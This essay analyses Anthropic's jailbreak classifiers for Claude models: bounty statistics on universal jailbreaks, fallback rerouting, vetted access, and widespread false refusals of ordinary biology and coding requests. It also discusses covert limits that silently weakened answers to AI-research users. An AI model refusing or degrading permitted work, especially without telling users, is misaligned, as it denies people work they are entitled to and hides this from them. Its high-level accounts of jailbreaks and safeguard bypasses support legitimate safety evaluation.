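The absence of a universal jailbreak is weak evidence too. In 695,000 queries against the older design, attackers found four attacks that got passing answers to all eight questions. At that rate, 198,000 queries would produce about one such attack on average, and none about a third of the time.

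Together, the three systems that judge whole exchanges had eight vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If all the systems were equally strong, a difference at least this large in favour of the three would occur about 4.5% of the time. This supports the view that judging the reply beside its prompt improved protection, and does so more firmly than comparing the systems separately, although it again assumes the vulnerabilities are independent.

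The new system is unlikely to be much weaker than the older design, which used nearly 30 times as much computing, but it could still be substantially weaker than the cascade. With one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries. At the top of that range, the rate would be about one and a half times the older design's and about three times the cascade's.

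### Differences between the tests

Queries in different tests probably weren't equivalent, though the statistics treat them as if they were. Anthropic changed the rules between the second and third tests and kept the changes when testing the production-grade system. It replaced four of the questions, handed out practice material and raised the top reward to $35,000. It also added a 5% bonus for each further answer with at least three-quarters of the detail an unguarded model would give.

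These changes should have produced better attacks, which makes the low rate more impressive. But Anthropic also lowered the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions. An attack that worked on six of the eight questions would still count as a high-risk vulnerability, but whoever found it now had more reason to keep working on it than to report it.

Queries were also free, as in the cascade's test. Attackers made about 114 per hour, or one every 32 seconds, so many must have been quick variations or scripted attempts, which lower the rate of vulnerabilities per thousand queries. Anthropic left out users with refusals on 5% or fewer of their queries, to exclude people using the free access for something else. This rule could also exclude an attacker who evades the classifiers nearly every time.

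The attackers also faced different guarded models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet behind the older design and Sonnet 4.5 behind the new one. Cunningham and colleagues had argued that this matters little because robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. That argument is less convincing for the production-grade system, which first checks the guarded model's activations with a probe. A model that represents dangerous requests more clearly would improve the probe even if the probe's design stayed the same.

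The production-grade system also refused about 40% more ordinary queries than the cascade. A stricter threshold stops more attacks, so some of the system's apparent advantage may come from refusing more.

The researchers also report how long attackers needed to find vulnerabilities. The single vulnerability took 30 hours to find, longer than the first vulnerability in any other system. This comparison favors the system with only one vulnerability, because the shortest of 13 search times will usually be much shorter than a single search time, even if the systems are equally hard to break. Vulnerabilities in the cascade took 33 hours to find on average, slightly longer than the single vulnerability.

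### Tests by outsiders and later changes

According to Anthropic, government testers in the United States and Britain examined several earlier versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. In February 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic said that government and private testers found no universal jailbreaks before the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June (Quartz, 2026). Days after that launch, someone reported a jailbreak that Anthropic classed as potentially "narrow, non-universal" (Willison, 2026).

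Neither result necessarily applies to the system in the January paper, because Anthropic has repeatedly changed its classifiers, both to make them more robust and to reduce costs, according to its February 2026 risk report. It generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before a significant change. The bounty programme has averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025, and by February it paid up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak.

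The company relies on this bounty programme more than it used to. When it released Opus 4, it also planned to use offline monitors to look for missed jailbreaks. By February 2026 it had made this a lower priority because the results hadn't been actionable enough. Offline monitoring covers what real users do, whereas bounty participants may attack only eight biology questions. An attack that works on chemistry but not on biology would probably not turn up in the bounty.

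## Fallback models and vetted access when false refusals remain

A developer that can't eliminate false refusals can reduce their effect on users. It can pass flagged requests to a less capable fallback model, or exempt users whose identity and work it has checked.

The benefit of fallback depends on how much worse the second model is. Suppose, for illustration, that an answer from the best model is worth 1 to a user, an answer from an older model is worth 0.8, and a refusal is worth nothing. The user loses 1 from a mistaken refusal and 0.2 from a mistaken fallback, so the developer could make five times as many mistakes with the same total loss to users. An attacker benefits too, because a correctly flagged request still gets the older model's answer. Fallback is therefore safe only if the older model can't give much dangerous help or has adequate safeguards of its own.

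### From an offer to automatic rerouting

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it acknowledged that its safety classifiers would sometimes stop harmless conversations. It let users continue those conversations with Claude Sonnet 4, which posed less of a weapons risk. Users still saw the interruption and had to decide whether to switch.

Anthropic made the switch automatic with Claude Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5. The two are the same model with different safeguards, Fable for the general public and Mythos for vetted users. At launch, Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests in these areas, and the user received a notice.

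According to Anthropic's (2026) system card for Fable, what happens to a flagged request depends on how the user reaches the model. The web, desktop and mobile apps automatically send the request to the Opus model. The main programming interface (API) blocks it by default and returns a reason, but developers can turn on automatic fallback or write code that retries with another model. Fallback adds to refusal rather than replacing it, because the older classifiers for chemical and biological weapons remain in place.

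Anthropic reported that fallback occurred in less than 5% of sessions. Its earlier production-grade system had flagged 0.05% of queries. At that rate, assuming independent flags, sessions would need to average about 100 queries for 5% of them to be affected. Unless the true share was far below 5%, the Fable classifiers probably flagged requests much more often than the earlier system. That was largely deliberate, because the new classifiers covered whole fields of legitimate work.

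### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology

For earlier models, Anthropic blocked only a narrow range of questions related to biological weapons. When it launched Fable, it said it no longer trusted that approach because its models had become better at practical scientific work and because it was now concerned about well-resourced groups that might use a model for dangerous research. The earlier safeguards were aimed mainly at people with basic training.

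The system card sets two thresholds for these dangers. CB-1 covers help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic training, the same group considered in the threshold behind Claude Opus 4's safeguards. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1. It concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

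The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless exercise in plant biology. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist outperformed every specialist team, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Six teams are too few to establish that the model had made specialist knowledge unnecessary, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

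However, reviewers rarely considered the model's ideas new, and the model sometimes carried out plans after noticing flaws in them. In a separate trial on catastrophic biological scenarios, every team's plan had critical gaps. Anthropic still expected the model to speed up expert weapons teams and improve their chances of success.

This evidence is a reason to restrict advanced research, but not to block questions about blood tests. Anthropic blocked both because it didn't yet have a classifier that could separate them well enough. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) confirms that the company intentionally launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

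Fallback made that choice easier. A chatbot that refused to discuss biology at all would have been hard to sell as a general product, but one that answered with Opus 4.8 was still useful. Because each mistake did less harm, Anthropic could accept many more of them. In the invented example, a system that made 20 times as many mistakes, each a fifth as harmful, would do four times as much total harm to users.

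### What users reported

*'Access versus catastrophe'* (Constantin, 2026) describes reports of harmless requests triggering the safeguards and of sessions stopping mid-task. Fable's caution about biology became a running joke, and one observer complained that it still wouldn't explain how babies are made.

Automatic fallback should keep a session from stopping, so some of those reports may have come from software that used the API without fallback. Benchmark results Anthropic published later show that this can happen. On a computer-use test, Fable scored zero on every task in which the safeguards intervened, although on most other tests an Opus model finished such tasks.

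In a June guest post for Cremieux, *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist objected that the launch safeguards blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The biologist also speculated that a user's past interest in biology could cause Fable to refuse everything. More broadly, the biologist argued that Anthropic had made strong claims about biological risk without showing much competence in biology, and that governments might respond with rules that hold back research into new treatments.

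In the launch announcement, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had sped up parts of the company's own drug-design work about tenfold. Fable users who asked for similar help with legitimate research got Opus 4.8 instead. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that the rerouting quickly drew a backlash from AI researchers.

Fallback also complicated independent testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that Anthropic's coding tool recorded a switch to Opus in a separate log entry, not in the answer. To measure Fable's own performance, evaluators had to search the logs and remove the tasks Opus had completed. Most evaluators used the API, where a flagged request got no answer unless they had enabled fallback. The same model could therefore get different scores depending on the setup.

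### Hidden limits on AI research

At launch, Fable also had a safeguard that gave users no notice. It applied to people building advanced language models, because Anthropic worried about speeding up competitors whose safety measures might be weaker. According to the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), Fable would keep answering these requests but less effectively. The possible methods included changing the prompt, altering the model's internal activations and retraining a small part of the model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

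Willison believed Anthropic had never before announced silent interventions like these. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic replaced the hidden limits with visible fallback to an Opus model within two days of the launch.

The low rate doesn't resolve the objection, because a silent limit could do more damage to the affected users than a refusal. Users who don't know that an answer was deliberately weakened may blame the prompt or conclude that the idea doesn't work. After a refusal or a fallback notice, they could rephrase the question, try another product or report the mistake. Silent limits also lead to fewer complaints, so the developer learns less about false positives.

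### How Anthropic rewrote the biology rules

Anthropic changed the biology classifier on 6 August 2026. Over several weeks, the company had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then updated the training data to match the new rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research.

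The launch classifier had a wide safety margin, a range of requests that Anthropic blocked as a precaution even though they were very likely harmless. The new version has a narrower margin, so it allows far more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school or university biology, and more clinical questions from healthcare professionals.

Fable still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model. On a help page, Anthropic adds drug design to this list and advises against using Fable for professional biology research. By August, the fallback model for biology was Opus 5, which was newer than Opus 4.8 but less capable at biology than Fable. Using the newer model also reduced the harm from the remaining mistakes, separately from any change to the classifier.

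In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. That figure includes both correct and mistaken fallbacks, so it doesn't measure the drop in false positives. The invented numbers below show two ways to get the same reduction.

| Requests rerouted | At launch | August, detection unchanged | August, detection weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or restricted research | 100 | 100 | 70 |
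| Harmless | 900 | 50 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |

Both versions reduce fallbacks by 85%. False positives fall by 94% in the first and 91% in the second, but the second misses 30% of the requests that the launch classifier caught. Readers could tell these cases apart if Anthropic published how many harmful or restricted requests each classifier catches on the same test set, but its post doesn't include those figures. The statement that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for restricted content is somewhat reassuring, but it could still be true if the classifier caught moderately fewer of those requests.

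The 85% figure limits how accurate the launch classifier could have been. If the new version still catches everything it should, restricted requests made up at most 15% of the original biology fallbacks, and the rest were mistakes even by Anthropic's own rules.

Anthropic later described the figure differently. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, the new safeguards fire 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. This claim covers false positives only on basic questions. Both descriptions could be true if nearly all the original fallbacks were for such questions, but Anthropic hasn't published the counts that would confirm this.

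Neither figure reflects a professional biologist's experience. If a question about vaccine research is dual-use, Anthropic counts blocking it as correct, but the researcher who asked it would call it a false refusal. Even a classifier that followed the new rules perfectly would block a large share of the questions that researcher asks in a working day.

A known catch by the biology classifiers doesn't help test the revision either, because it came three months before the August change and before the launch of Fable. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that the classifiers flagged a request in May 2026 from someone affiliated with a military research institute. The person wanted help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity.

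### Changes to the cyber safeguards and to Fable 5.2

In cybersecurity, false positives rose before they fell. Fable became unavailable days after its launch, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access. According to DIGIT, Anthropic attributed the restrictions to a technique Amazon researchers had found to bypass Fable's safeguards. The researchers used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic noted that other models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerability.

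When Anthropic brought Fable back in July, it added a new cyber classifier and acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. According to a September post by the developer paddo, users thought the model had become less intelligent until an outside benchmark company found that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

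The table lists the main changes that Anthropic reported after the launch.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| July | New cyber classifier | More harmless coding requests flagged |
| August | New biology rules, data and classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September | Fable 5.1 with revised cyber safeguards | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code |
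| November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

Anthropic described the September change both as 60% fewer false positives and as 60% fewer interventions. These would be the same only if every intervention that disappeared had been a mistake. Part of the reduction came from a new policy of letting Fable find software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. For example, a request to search a program for flaws would have been correctly blocked in August but allowed in September. Anthropic also made the comparison with the previous safeguards on Fable 5, so some of the improvement may only have reversed the increase in July.

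Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40% with the November release. If these two categories made up nearly all blocks, an overall fall of 55% means about three-quarters of the blocks on Fable 5.1 concerned cybersecurity.

Multiplying the successive reductions puts biology fallbacks at roughly 9% of their launch level ($0.15 \times 0.60$) and cyber interventions at roughly 16% of their level before September ($0.40 \times 0.40$). This assumes that the percentages apply to similar traffic, but Anthropic measured the September cyber figure only in Claude Code and the November figures across three products.

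There is somewhat more evidence about detection for cybersecurity than for biology. Two outside organisations tested the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1, Gray Swan ran automated tests, and Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. In November, Anthropic said the Fable 5.2 safeguards were as robust as those on Fable 5.1, but the reports of that claim give no detection rates.

Some defensive requests still trigger fallback. Le Goff's *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* mentions an independent evaluation in which Fable 5.2 passed a request for an application-hardening plan to Opus 4.8. Campbell and colleagues had also found frequent refusals of hardening requests. One example doesn't show how often fallback happens, but a security team would make this kind of request every week.

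### The objection to rerouting

Critics mainly object that people who choose and pay for Fable sometimes get a weaker model because a classifier made a mistake. These users may also have trouble telling how much of a long task each model completed. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points to an unusually direct measure of the loss in performance, which compares Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of coding tasks. The two are the same model, but Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos scored 60.9%, a gap of 5.1 points that paddo attributes to cyber safeguards intervening in tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

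If the gap isn't partly chance, the safeguards must have intervened in at least 5.1% of attempts, because replacing the model on one task can lower the average by at most that task's share of the total. The true rate was probably higher, since Opus 4.8 would have solved some of the rerouted tasks and Mythos would have failed others. Difficult coding tasks aren't typical of all use, but people who need the most capable model are more likely to have them.

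paddo also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. This could mean that the older model is easier to attack, which would give a wrongly rerouted user less protection as well as less capability. It could also result partly from the rerouting itself, because if the classifiers send most suspicious tasks to Opus, most successful attacks will happen there.

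Anthropic replies that fallback should be compared with the realistic alternatives. It says that an answer from Opus 4.8 is much better than a refusal, that users learn when the switch occurs, and that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. Without broad safeguards, it says, it would have kept Fable from everyone for longer. Anthropic also argues that frustration is minor compared with a possible catastrophe.

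The comparison with refusal is convincing for someone asking a single question in the app, but less so for an evaluator or a company whose software stops when the API blocks a request. The argument about delay supports a temporary safety margin, and the August revision is evidence that Anthropic meant it to be temporary. But Anthropic hasn't published how many harmful requests fell inside the wide margin, so whether it prevented any serious misuse is unknown.

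Rerouting also depends on a large enough capability gap between the two models, and later releases have narrowed that gap. A table on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* product page compares models on advanced cyber and biology tasks, with Opus 5.5 tested without its safeguards.

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack scenarios | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| Rediscovering known software vulnerabilities | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
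| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

Opus 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1 on all three. If Mythos 5.1 was too dangerous for unrestricted release, Opus 5.5 would be a poor fallback model without strong safeguards. This may be why Fable 5.2 still sent cyber requests to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5, although the original system card had described fallback to the most recent Opus model. An older fallback model gives attackers less help, but as Fable improves, users whose requests are wrongly flagged get a model that is further behind it.

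Anthropic has applied the same idea to whole accounts, restricting some suspicious ones to older models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, according to Leong. The person who asked for help with the chikungunya virus tried to reach less restricted models through a VPN after Claude refused, so a determined user may see an older model as a useful second choice.

### Who gets vetted access

For dual-use requests, a developer can check who is asking and relax the rules for that person's field. Anthropic had offered such exemptions since Claude Opus 4, and it developed larger programmes for the Mythos models.

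At first, only partners in Project Glasswing, organisations that defend important software and infrastructure, could use Mythos 5. They got the model without its cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned a parallel programme to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards, but not the cyber safeguards, for a small number of life-science researchers. After the suspension in June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to a group of US organisations that the government had approved.

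By November there were three main routes.

| Route | Who can use it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Verification Program | Vetted security teams | Advanced cyber capabilities on Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life-science researchers | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards suited to professional research |
| Claude Security | Claude Enterprise customers, even without cyber verification | A Mythos-based tool that scans code and tracks repairs |

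Anthropic had planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for participants in the life-science programme, but at launch it gave them safeguards designed for professional research and development instead. Participants can therefore still encounter false refusals, though presumably much less often. The safeguards for other subjects remain in full.

Claude Security limits what Mythos can be used for instead of who can use it. A company can have Mythos look for flaws in its code without getting a chat window where an employee could ask for an exploit. This serves many defenders with little vetting, but it doesn't help someone whose job includes penetration testing.

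Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations with beneficial projects in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply to the two verification programmes. On a smaller scale, Anthropic said that projects in a grant programme for rare-disease research might qualify for exemptions if they were likely to trigger the biology classifiers. The programme offered credits for Opus and other models approved for biology.

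OpenAI's GPT-5 system card also described a special-access programme that would give vetted customers in fields such as biodefence and the life sciences a less restricted version of the model, while still blocking help with weapons. For security work, OpenAI runs Trusted Access for Cyber. Liu, who enrolled in that programme, describes Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program as similar in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*.

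These programmes leave out many people with legitimate work. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only US organisations could use it, so a vaccine laboratory in Brazil or a hospital security team in Germany had to wait. Independent researchers, students and small companies may find it harder than large institutions to prove their credentials. An application still under review also doesn't help someone who needs an answer today.

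Vetted customers may also have to give up some privacy. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from Mythos models for 30 days by default, which may be unacceptable to a company with confidential drug research or details of unrepaired vulnerabilities. Anthropic has developed an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage and runs automated monitoring there. Until that is available, eligible members of the cyber programme who already have an agreement that Anthropic retains no data can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2.

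Checking credentials also doesn't establish intent. The people in Anthropic's threat report included scientists and state-backed research groups, some of whom could presumably have proved they were real biologists. Anthropic's reliance on the US government and US organisations addresses part of this problem by excluding foreign military institutes, but it also excludes most of the world's other biologists. A broader programme would need experts to spend time examining every applicant's project and their institution's safety controls.
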